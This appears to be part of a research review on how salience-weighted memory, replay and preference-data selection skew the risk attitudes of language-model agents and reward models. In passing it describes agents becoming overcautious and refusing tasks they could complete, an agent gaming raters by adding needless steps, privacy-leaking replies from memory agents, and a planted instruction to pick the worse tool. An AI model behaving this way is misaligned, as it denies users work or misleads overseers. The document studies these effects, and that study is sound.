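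Both experiments suggest that changing what people remember can change how much risk they take. But a picture of a win might also improve someone's mood or seem like a hint, and a general way of thinking could affect people's choices without changing what they remember. Even if the pictures worked by bringing a win to mind, the researchers chose which memory to prompt, so that experiment doesn't show that people's memories favour extreme outcomes in the same way without a prompt.

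## Salience-weighted memory in language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model can revisit a past run in two ways. Its developers can train the model again on the record of that run, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. Or the agent can store text about the run and read it before a later run, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Only retraining is replay in the sense used so far.

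Retraining can affect everything the model does and is hard to undo, while stored text has an effect only when the agent retrieves it, and anyone can delete it. However, stored text has no equivalent of importance weights, which let a training algorithm shrink an update by a known factor. Nobody can set in advance how much a sentence in the prompt will change the model's next choice.

### Keeping the least expected examples

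Language models that learn one task after another tend to lose their skill at the earlier ones. Replaying some old examples alongside the new ones reduces this forgetting. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, proposed keeping the examples that the model finds least likely. They score a sequence of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) by its average negative log-likelihood:

$$s = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}, x)$$

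Here $p$ is the probability the model assigned to token $z_t$ given the input $x$ and the earlier tokens. The score is 0.69 if every token had a probability of one half, and 2.30 if every token had a probability of one tenth. The score measures surprise about text rather than reward, so it doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones.

The researchers trained T5, an older Google model, on 15 text-classification tasks, one after another. The buffer held roughly the most surprising 2% of the examples, shared equally among the tasks seen so far. After the last task, average accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 69.1% for a buffer of examples chosen uniformly at random. Training on all the tasks at once gave 76.3%.

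Much of the gain came from dividing the buffer equally among the tasks. When Hazard and colleagues kept the equal shares but chose examples at random, accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 74.2% for surprising examples. With the smallest buffer they tried, random examples did slightly better. They also cite two earlier comparisons in which selecting examples by surprise did worse than selecting them at random.

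Choosing what to keep can distort a memory more than choosing what to replay. PER keeps ordinary transitions in the buffer and replays them less often, so importance weights can restore the true proportions, but they can't restore examples the agent has discarded. For the lever that pays 6 nine times in ten and loses 4 otherwise, a model that had learned these odds would assign a lower probability to a loss than to a win. After 1,000 pulls, a memory of the 20 most surprising results would contain only losses, and replaying them would teach the model that the lever always loses. For the lever that pays 4 nine times in ten and 14 otherwise, the memory would contain only payoffs of 14.

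Something similar may have happened when Hazard and colleagues measured surprise on the answer label alone. Accuracy fell to 61.2%, and they think the buffer filled with the few most surprising labels while others never entered it. Measuring surprise over the whole sequence avoided this. In classification, the right answer doesn't depend on luck, so discarding typical examples does little harm, and these tests don't show how the method would treat a gamble.

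### Replaying failures five times

Ravindran (2025), in *CosmoCore*, applied emotional tagging to code generation. The inspiration was a puppy that stopped chewing rugs after one scolding. A small neural network tags each attempt at a program with a valence $v$ from −1 to 1 and an arousal $a$ from 0 to 1. The priority of an attempt is

$$p_i = |\delta_i| + 0.6\,|v_i|\,a_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the TD error. Ravindran defines arousal as a rescaled TD error, so what the formula calls arousal is really surprise. An attempt with a TD error of 0.8, a valence of −0.9 and an arousal of 0.8 gets a priority of 1.23.

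A success with a valence of +0.9 would get the same 1.23, because the formula ignores the sign of the valence. The published algorithm instead trains five times on an attempt with a valence below −0.5 and gives successes no extra replays. The formula would therefore skew learning towards both extremes, while the algorithm would skew it only towards failures. The method also deletes most routine successes and has no importance weights.

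Ravindran reports that the share of faulty programs fell from 25% to 13% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, which is a reduction of 48%, and that the reduction on a second benchmark was 40%. The rest of the paper gives reasons to doubt these figures. In a demonstration run on 10 of the problems, every attempt failed with or without the method, which Ravindran attributes to an untrained model and tagger. In the published algorithm, the tagger receives only the prompt, so it would give the same valence to a working program and a broken one written for the same prompt.

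The paper also claims that the method makes the model explore more, as measured by entropy, which is higher when its outputs are more varied. But the algorithm draws a random number between 0.2 and 0.8 for each attempt instead of calculating entropy. The averages in the demonstration run, 0.47 to 0.49, are about what random draws would give.

Replaying failures more often than successes could make an agent too cautious. Suppose the agent earns 1 for working code, loses 1 for broken code and gets 0 for declining the task. It should attempt anything it expects to get right more than half the time. If training counts each failure five times, an attempt with success probability $p$ looks worthwhile only when $p > 5(1-p)$, which means $p$ is above about 83%. The agent would turn down tasks it could complete four times out of five. Ravindran's benchmarks measure only whether the code works, so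 they couldn't detect this caution.

Training on failures could make a model's approaches more or less varied. Suppose a model uses three approaches to a problem 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and training on a failure halves the probability of the approach that failed while the others grow in proportion. If the most common approach failed, the split becomes more varied, at 30%, 52.5% and 17.5%. If the rarest failed, it becomes less varied, at about 63%, 32% and 5%.

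### Copying from memory

Many agents store past runs as text and retrieve the ones most similar to the task at hand. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents: one that answered questions about health records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified network attacks. They found that the more a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call experience-following.

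Copying helps if the stored output was right. The researchers started each agent with the same small memory and varied what it added. The figures are success rates in percent:

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
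| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored everything performed worse than agents that stored nothing new. To see why, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved at once. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions grew over time, because the uncorrected agent was copying its earlier mistakes and saving the copies as new records.

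Keeping only successes is selection by valence. It suits tasks like these, where the agent needs a good example to imitate. An agent that has to judge odds would be worse off, because a memory without failures makes a tool that works half the time look as reliable as one that always works.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had led to poor results in later tasks. Deletion raised accuracy on health records from 38.9% to 42.7% when those results were judged accurately, but lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them more roughly. A record can be deleted only after the agent has used it several times. Without that delay, one unlucky result could permanently remove a good record, much as in the hot stove effect.

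### Retrieving what seems important

Some agents retrieve memories by importance as well as similarity. The best-known example is Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town. A language model rated each memory's importance, and the system combined that rating with scores for recency and relevance.

Importance ratings could have a similar effect to prioritized sampling. Suppose an agent has used a tool ten times, with nine routine successes and one serious failure, and has room to read three records. If it rates the failure as the most important, it will read one failure and two successes every time. The tool will seem to fail one time in three instead of one time in ten. The simplest correction is to show the agent the total number of successes and failures.

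In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested eight memory designs, including Generative Agents, in simulated offices. They looked for unsafe replies that an agent gave with its memory but not without it, such as revealing one patient's records to another. On a fixed set of requests, these replies usually became more common as the agent accumulated ordinary, harmless experience. Designs that searched widely through old memories, including Generative Agents, reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while a short-term memory design usually stayed between 10% and 20%. The requests had already caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates would be lower in normal use.

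The designs differed in many ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of importance ratings. Al-Tawaha and colleagues emphasized two other differences more: how far back a design searches and whether it returns summaries, which can merge details from separate events. The unsafe replies mostly involved privacy and outdated information, so they don't show a change in how the agents treated gambles.

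Choosing memories by surprise can improve an agent's recall. In *Worth Remembering*, Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026) had a robot save short video clips when its camera view changed unexpectedly, about 1.3 times a minute. A language model then answered questions about the journey with 79.6% accuracy, compared with 76.1% when the robot saved the same number of clips at regular or random times. The researchers measured surprise in a compressed representation of the video that omits unpredictable detail such as rustling leaves, which avoids one version of the noisy TV problem. Questions about a journey are likely to concern unusual moments, so a memory full of them is useful for answering, but it would be a poor guide to how often those moments occur.

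### Lessons written after bad luck

Showing an agent the totals doesn't always protect it from a misleading lesson. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in 256 imaginary settings, each with a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that cost the same. The agents saw a complete log of the last 180 to 365 runs, in which one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

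For each setting, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run with one of the tools and assigned it a success or a temporary failure. A language model wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would use first next time.

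A single result should hardly matter in this study. In one sample log, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145, so one more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%. The study used only settings in which the better tool would stay clearly ahead after any one result. Nakayashiki published the study plan in advance, and eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers.

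After a chance failure of the better tool, agents that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for agents that read either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run. After a success, the rate was 0.1% with either the lesson or the irrelevant note. The study's main measure is how much more the failure increased this rate with the lesson than with the irrelevant note. The difference was 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6.

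The lesson had this effect only when combined with news of the failure. Agents that read the same lesson after the better tool had succeeded chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. Nakayashiki didn't test a note that only repeated the news, so hearing about the failure twice may explain part of the effect.

Some of the switching may also have been reasonable. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, and the effect there was 4.2 points. In the other half, the effect was 18.1 points, but those agents could have suspected that the tool was still broken. The 4.2-point effect is therefore the better measure of clear error.

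### Why lucky successes had no such effect

After the worse tool succeeded by luck, agents chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The corresponding effect was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. The two situations differed in more than whether the outcome was good or bad, so the results don't establish that bad outcomes influence agents more than good ones.

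For failed runs, ReasoningBank instructs the writer to work out why the run failed and how to prevent the failure, which assumes something was wrong with the run. The instructions for successes don't call for a change. The scripted agent also gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

The better tool's failure was also more surprising than the worse tool's "lucky" success, because the better tool failed only 7% to 20% of the time, while the worse one succeeded at least half the time. A fairer test of valence would compare a failure and a success that were equally unlikely.

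Two changes to the writing instructions reduced the effect of bad luck. One added three sentences that told the writer to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known at the time. This lowered the rate of wrong choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used a single set of instructions after successes and failures, and told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%. The models differed widely, as this table of wrong choices after a chance failure shows:

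| Model | Original lesson | Lesson with soundness check | Lesson from single instructions | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
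| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much. Nakayashiki tested them only with failures that didn't indicate a real fault, so they might also stop an agent from learning that a tool has broken.

Each model read its own lessons, so a low rate could mean that it wrote them carefully or that it read them carefully. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance" and advised keeping the better tool. In another setting, Qwen 3.8 Max advised trying the other backup tool if the first one failed. That advice makes sense during a run, but in the next session the model applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool.

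Nakayashiki also gave the agents a note that told them to use the worse tool without giving a reason. Some agents resisted this note but were misled by the lessons. Kimi K3 never followed the note in 1,024 answers, but one in eight of its choices was wrong after a lesson drawn from bad luck. A developer who tested only for planted instructions would have missed this problem.

These wrong choices don't show a changed risk attitude. Both tools offered the same two outcomes at the same cost, but one was more likely to succeed, so a cautious agent and a reckless one should both pick it. To test risk attitudes this way, the lesson would have to be about a safe tool and a risky one with equal average results.

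### Errors that outlive a lesson

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent reads a faulty lesson, acts on it and stores a record of the run. Later it writes a new lesson from that record, which repeats the error even if the original lesson has been deleted.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store past runs but not the lessons drawn from them. Before each task, the agent retrieves past runs and, if it seems useful, writes guidance from them, which it discards afterwards. They tested this with three models on household, shopping and science tasks, over ten rounds of experience. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, the agents succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that relied on stored runs alone, 49.0% for those that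 relied on stored lessons alone, and 49.3% for those that used both.

A more direct comparison varied only whether the agent saved its guidance. In all four settings tested, agents did better when they discarded it. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it saved it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the stronger of the two models, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

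The evidence for the cycle is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they read it. In most of the six settings, lessons descended from flagged lessons were more likely, by up to 55 percentage points, to be flagged too. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, which would make both the original lessons and their descendants look harmful. The researchers say the link doesn't establish causation.

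Saved lessons can also help. On 30 tasks with everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The three-point drop with wrong lessons is only about one task, so correct lessons helped more than wrong ones hurt.

The study also gives limited evidence on learning mainly from failures. The agent could write its guidance from successful runs or by analysing failed ones, with at most one success for contrast. When the researchers made Qwen3-Coder-Next use one method throughout, analysing failures never worked best. Planning from successes worked best for household tasks, and imitating successes worked best for shopping. Letting the agent choose a method for each task worked better than any fixed method. These tests measured success, so they can't show whether guidance from failures made the agent more cautious.

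### When memory changes the risk attitude

A language model can also learn from a series of payoffs within a single conversation, without retraining or a stored lesson. Nakayashiki cites experiments in which language models making repeated choices weighted good and bad outcomes unequally, and others in which they reacted strongly to the most recent outcomes.

An agent that reacts strongly to recent outcomes can look reckless or cautious, depending on which outcomes it observes. Suppose it chooses between a sure 5 and a lever that pays 6 nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 4, and it judges the lever only by the last payoff it observed. If it observes the lever's result every round, even when it takes the sure 5, it will choose the lever after every 6, or about 90% of the time. If it observes only the payoffs it receives, it will switch to the sure 5 after the first loss and never try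 the lever again.

*Memory and Generative AI* (Zheng, 2025) separated what models believed about a gamble from whether they took it. Eight OpenAI models chose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid out 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the models had to infer which they had. If $q$ is the chance that the stock is good, the stock's average payoff is $10q - 5$ dollars, so it beats the bond only when $q$ is above 80%.

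The models overestimated the probability $q$ when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. Zheng links this to loss aversion, but it looks more like the probability weighting in prospect theory.

Before each choice, the models also saw an unrelated picture, such as a delighted investor or a defeated sports team, and described what it brought to mind. They were 17.7% more likely to choose the stock after the most positive pictures than after the most negative ones. Their estimates of $q$ didn't change noticeably, so wrong estimates of the odds don't seem to explain the difference. This makes the result better evidence of a shift in risk attitude than a change in choices alone would be.

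Zheng then changed GPT-4o-mini's parameters by training it further on invented news stories about companies, either positive or negative. The version trained on positive news chose the stock 65% of the time, and the version trained on negative news chose it 49%. Training on invented restaurant reviews, which are unrelated to stocks, had a similar effect. The model chose the stock 49% of the time after positive reviews and 36% after negative ones.

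The retrained versions also took five tests of risk-taking, including two standard economics tasks and a question asking the model to rate its own risk aversion. The version with positive training was more willing to take risks in all five. These tests involved no learning from payoffs, so the difference couldn't come from a skewed record of what a gamble had paid. Of the language-model results here, these come closest to showing that memory can change a risk attitude. Zheng attributes the difference to recalled good experiences crowding out bad ones, which raises the value the agent expects from a gamble.

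How an agent stores a loss may also affect the risks it takes. In *Emotional Cost Functions for AI Safety* (Mopgar, 2026), some agents wrote vivid first-person accounts of their losses and read the whole story before every response, while others stored the losses as numerical penalties. The agents with written accounts accepted moderate opportunities 90% to 100% of the time, but those with numerical penalties wrongly refused them 90% of the time. The check on these results used only ten repetitions, and an agent might refuse an opportunity either because it dislikes risk or because it misjudges the odds.

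Neither study tested replay directly. Mopgar varied how agents recorded a loss, not how often they returned to it. Zheng trained models on other people's invented experiences, using different texts for the positive and negative versions. With salience-weighted replay, two copies of a model would instead train on the same experiences in different proportions.

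## Consequences for reward models learned from people

An agent with an accurate memory can still learn a skewed risk attitude from its reward. Language models often get their reward from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses. Developers may train the reward model on an unrepresentative selection of these comparisons, and the people who made them may have relied on an unrepresentative memory of what they saw.

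### Fitting rewards to comparisons

A rater sees two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe the usual way to turn such answers into rewards, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If $P$ is the probability of preferring A, the gap is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. A gap of 0 gives a $P$ of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

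Training adjusts the rewards to minimize $-\ln$ of the probability that the reward model gave to each rater's actual answer. If the model gives probability $P$ to a rater preferring A, an answer for A pushes the gap between A's reward and B's up with strength $1-P$, and an answer for B pushes it down with strength $P$. Each push therefore equals the size of the prediction error. If 90% of raters prefer A, the pushes balance when $0.9(1-P) = 0.1P$, which is at $P = 0.9$. The developers then train a language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for a response depends on how much more likely training has made that response.

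### Choosing pairs and choosing answers

Developers can choose which pairs to show raters without distorting the result if the reward model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches the true log-odds of every pair. Showing raters more close calls doesn't change how they split on any one pair, but choosing which of their answers to keep does.

Suppose training replays each answer with a priority of $|\text{error}|^{\alpha}$ and no importance weights. If a fraction $q$ of raters prefer A, the pushes now balance when

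$$q\,(1-P)^{1+\alpha} = (1-q)\,P^{1+\alpha}$$

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Surprise-weighted replay therefore divides every log-odds by $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1, and the model learns a 90% preference as 75%. With Schaul's setting of $\alpha = 0.6$, it learns the same preference as about 80%.

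If training counts one kind of answer $m$ times, whatever the model predicted, it multiplies the odds of that answer by $m$ and so adds $\ln m$ to the reward gap. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) derives the same shift for any model of this type whose training data over-represent one answer. With $m = 3$, the odds for a 60/40 split rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the model learns about 82/18. A minority view can also become the majority view, because an answer counted three times wins if more than a quarter of raters gave it.

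These two distortions have very different consequences for risk. Imagine an agent that can attempt a task or decline it, and set the reward for declining at 0:

| Training answers | Success | Failure | Agent attempts the task if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| True proportions | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Replayed by surprise, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
| Answers against failures counted three times | 1 | −2.1 | 68% |

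Replay by surprise halves every gap between learned rewards, so the agent ranks all gambles as before. The only difference is that the penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour is now twice as large relative to the reward, which keeps the agent closer to that behaviour. Over-counting answers in which people reject a failure widens only the gaps that involve a failure, so the agent turns down tasks it should attempt.

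Filtering people's answers once, with a fixed model, can distort a reward model more than replaying surprising answers more often. Fithian and Hastie analyse a scheme that keeps each answer with a probability equal to an earlier model's error on it. If answers split 90/10 and the earlier model predicts that split correctly, the scheme keeps a tenth of the majority's answers and nine tenths of the minority's, which leaves equal numbers of each. A reward model trained on the remaining answers would learn that people are evenly split. Fithian and Hastie correct for this by adding the earlier model's log-odds back after training.

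Focal loss, a technique from object detection, resembles replay by surprise. It multiplies the penalty for each answer by $(1-P)^{\gamma}$, where $P$ is now the probability that the model gave to that answer, so training concentrates on the answers it predicted badly. With $\gamma = 1$, the model learns a 90% preference as about 77%, rather than the 75% that replay gives, because focal loss multiplies the penalty, whereas replay multiplies its slope. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss still identifies the likelier answer but misstates its probability, and that a fixed formula recovers the true probability. The equivalent correction for replay by surprise is to multiply every gap by $1+\alpha$.

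That repair depends on the model being well specified, and real reward models rarely are. Fithian and Hastie use an invented disease to show what can go wrong. Oatmeal raises the risk for the tenth of people with a family history of the disease and lowers it for everyone else, but the model assumes that oatmeal multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. When the model is fitted to the whole population, the estimate is that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. When it is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, with the standard correction, the estimate is that oatmeal lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.44. The estimates differ because the selection changed which people had the most influence on the fit.

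Importance weights avoid this problem. *Surprise sampling* (Shen, Chen and Yu, 2020) divides each example's penalty by its probability of selection and shows that the estimate then converges to what the full data would have given, even if the model is misspecified and the initial guess about what is surprising was wrong. The weights work only if every answer had some chance of being selected. They also correct only for how answers were selected, so any skew in the raters' answers remains.

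### Experiments on selecting preference data

Developers have selected pairs by uncertainty since the early work on training reward models from human preferences. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), three reward predictors scored ten times as many pairs of video clips as people would see, and people judged the pairs on which their predictions differed most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes asking people about near-ties, where an answer should be most informative. Both methods select pairs before anyone has judged them, so neither should bias a well-specified model.

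It is less clear whether choosing uncertain comparisons helps. Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing which two responses to judge, with a language model as the judge. For training reward models, choosing the most uncertain comparison raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.297. Choosing at random raised it by 0.278, so the difference was just under the 0.02 they count as meaningful. Choosing the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality raised it most, by 0.339. When they trained language models on the same comparisons, choosing by uncertainty did worse than choosing at random, and choosing large gaps did much better. They think near-ties give noisy answers.

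*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixed rule that picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest predicted gaps. The rule won almost no more comparisons than random selection and took about twenty times as long per update. But it protected one small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability under random selection. The paper tested only models with up to seven billion parameters.

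Other researchers select after seeing the answer, where the derivations predict a skew. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used an already trained model to score both responses in each pair, subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, and kept the tenth of the pairs with the smallest result. Because they kept the sign, pairs in which the answer flatly contradicted the model came first. These are the accuracies of the resulting reward models on RewardBench:

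| Dataset | Smallest gaps (10%) | Random 10% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human judgements) | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

Reward models trained on the surprising tenth of the data always had higher overall scores than those trained on a random tenth, but they beat models trained on all the data only once. Some large losses don't show in the overall scores. On reasoning questions, the model trained on the surprising tenth of Skywork scored 61%, compared with 84% for the one trained on all of it.

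Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend nearly the opposite. They discarded the pairs with the highest loss, which have the smallest gaps, and their language models' win rates were 9% to 16% higher than with ordinary DPO. Wrong labels don't seem to be the main reason these pairs hurt training, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. Larger models could handle more of the hard pairs. The best share to keep was 64% for a model with three billion parameters and 81% for one with fourteen billion.

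Qi and colleagues included this method in their comparison, and it did worse than theirs on all four datasets. But they let each method keep only a tenth of the data, while Gao and colleagues had kept half or more. Both results could be right, because a model may already know most of what is in an easy tenth, and a difficult half may include a lot that it can't learn.

Discarding surprising answers also skews the odds, but in the opposite direction. If a filter removes the answers of the 10% who disagreed, the model learns that everyone agreed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reverses answers that conflict with its reward models instead of discarding them. People agreed with 92% of the reversed answers, so most of the originals were probably mistakes. With a weaker reward model as the filter, people agreed with only 57% of the reversals, close to the 50% expected by chance.

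Most of these distortions wouldn't show up in RewardBench accuracy, which measures how often the better response gets the higher score. Halving every score gap would leave accuracy unchanged, and adding $\ln 3$ to some gaps would change it only where the order flipped. A test for skew would compare the predicted percentages with raters' actual split, separately for answers in which raters punished a failure and answers in which they didn't.

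### How steady the raters are

The Bradley-Terry model treats each answer as a noisy measurement of a fixed preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often have no such preference, especially on questions of value. It draws on survey research in which people answer from whatever considerations are salient at the time, so their answers change when different considerations are salient. In two datasets of human judgements, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, though their inconsistency should have mostly cancelled out if it were pure noise.

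In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. Slight preferences were the least stable, so the paper tested its models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better". Training only on such pairs would be risky, because people who prefer one kind of response may feel more strongly than people who prefer the other. Suppose 60% of people prefer a bold response but only a fifth of them feel strongly, while 40% prefer a cautious one and three fifths of them feel strongly. The strong preferences would then favor the cautious response two to one.

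People also judge an agent by comparison with what it did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog whose behaviour was scripted. The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well in the first two episodes, and always acceptably in the last. People tended to reward the acceptable behaviour if the dog had behaved badly before and to punish it otherwise. Their feedback was closer to a prediction error than to a reward, so an algorithm that treats it as a reward will misestimate the behaviour's value.

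### Judging a long run from memory

An agent may work for hours before anyone rates the result. A rater who reviews the run must reduce many steps to one judgement, and psychologists have found that people do this selectively.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. The peak-end rule explains this choice. It holds that people judge an experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last, and mostly ignore its duration. The rule also explains why the eleven students who felt little or no relief at the end did not share this preference, splitting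 six to five in favour of the short trial.

The peak-end rule seems to apply to observers too, which matters more for reward models. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people read someone else's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. The readers thought the series 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second only adds more discomfort. The average of the worst and final ratings is 8 for the first series and 6 for the second. Doctors and nurses who judged how much a patient had suffered during a colonoscopy also went by the worst and final moments.

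A reward model that reproduced these peak-end judgements would distort what an agent learns. After a serious mistake, the agent could raise its score by adding a needless step that did slightly less harm. Its risk attitude would also shift. Suppose a safe plan does 1 unit of harm at each of ten steps, while a risky plan has an even chance of doing 20 units halfway through and otherwise does none. Both do 10 units of harm on average. A rater who averages the peak and the end gives the safe plan −1. The risky plan gets 0 if all goes well and −10 if it doesn't, for an average of −5. If the same numbers are benefits, the safe plan gets 1 and the risky plan 5. The agent would learn to avoid risk when outcomes are harmful and seek it when they are beneficial, much as the extreme-outcome rule predicts for people who learn gambles from experience.

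How far this applies to people who rate AI depends on how well the peak-end rule holds outside the laboratory. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, found a large effect. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, report its figures as a correlation of 0.58 across 174 results, with almost no effect of duration. But they point out that the plain average of an experience predicted people's judgements about equally well. The average did better than peaks and endings for whole days, holidays and some complex experiences. The effect also weakens when people judge an experience several weeks later.

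Checking an agent's work is probably more like a demanding mental task than like cold water. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, the average, peak and end of such a task each helped predict how much effort people remembered. A rater who averaged would distort risk less, since averaging over the ten steps in the example above gives both plans −1. The needless extra step would still improve the rating, because 2, 5, 8, 4 has a slightly lower average than 2, 5, 8. Neither kind of rater adds up rewards as reinforcement learning does.

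Some AI researchers have considered the peak-end rule in their work without measuring its effect. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that it could bias people who rate videos of agents. Its participants saw short clips side by side, on a loop and with no time limit, which should reduce the bias but would be impractical for a run that lasts all day. *Alignment in Time* (2026) instead treats the rule as a guide to what users care about, and gives an agent more computing power for recovering from its worst moments and finishing well. If the rule distorts people's judgements, this makes the agent look more reliable than it is. The case that peaks and endings skew reward models still rests mainly on studies of pain, film clips and other personal experiences.

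An agent might overweight peaks even if its raters were perfect. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) reports a similar bias in deep reinforcement learning with no human involved. The bias arises when an agent spreads credit for a reward back over its recent steps and its optimizer doesn't scale updates by how variable they are.

### Distorted memory or real dislike of risk

Suppose a person would accept a sure loss of up to 2.50 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 10. Perhaps they remember past bets accurately but feel losses twice as strongly as gains. The bet then feels like −5 on average, as does a sure loss of 2.50. Or perhaps they feel gains and losses equally but recall five losses for every three wins, so the bet seems to lose 2.50 on average. An assistant acting for this person should turn down such bets if the first explanation is right, but accept any bet that is even slightly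 favourable if the second is right.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour, faces this problem in general. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into actions, biases included. They prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour with a suitable planner. The same actions could come from someone who pursues their goals perfectly, someone who pursues the opposite goals and always fails, or someone with no goals who acts by rote.

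More observations don't help, because all of these explanations already predict them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the absurd ones are among the simplest. A sensible account has to describe both a person's goals and their biases, while "does whatever they do" only has to describe the behaviour. Choosing between the explanations therefore requires assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and these can't come from the behaviour itself.

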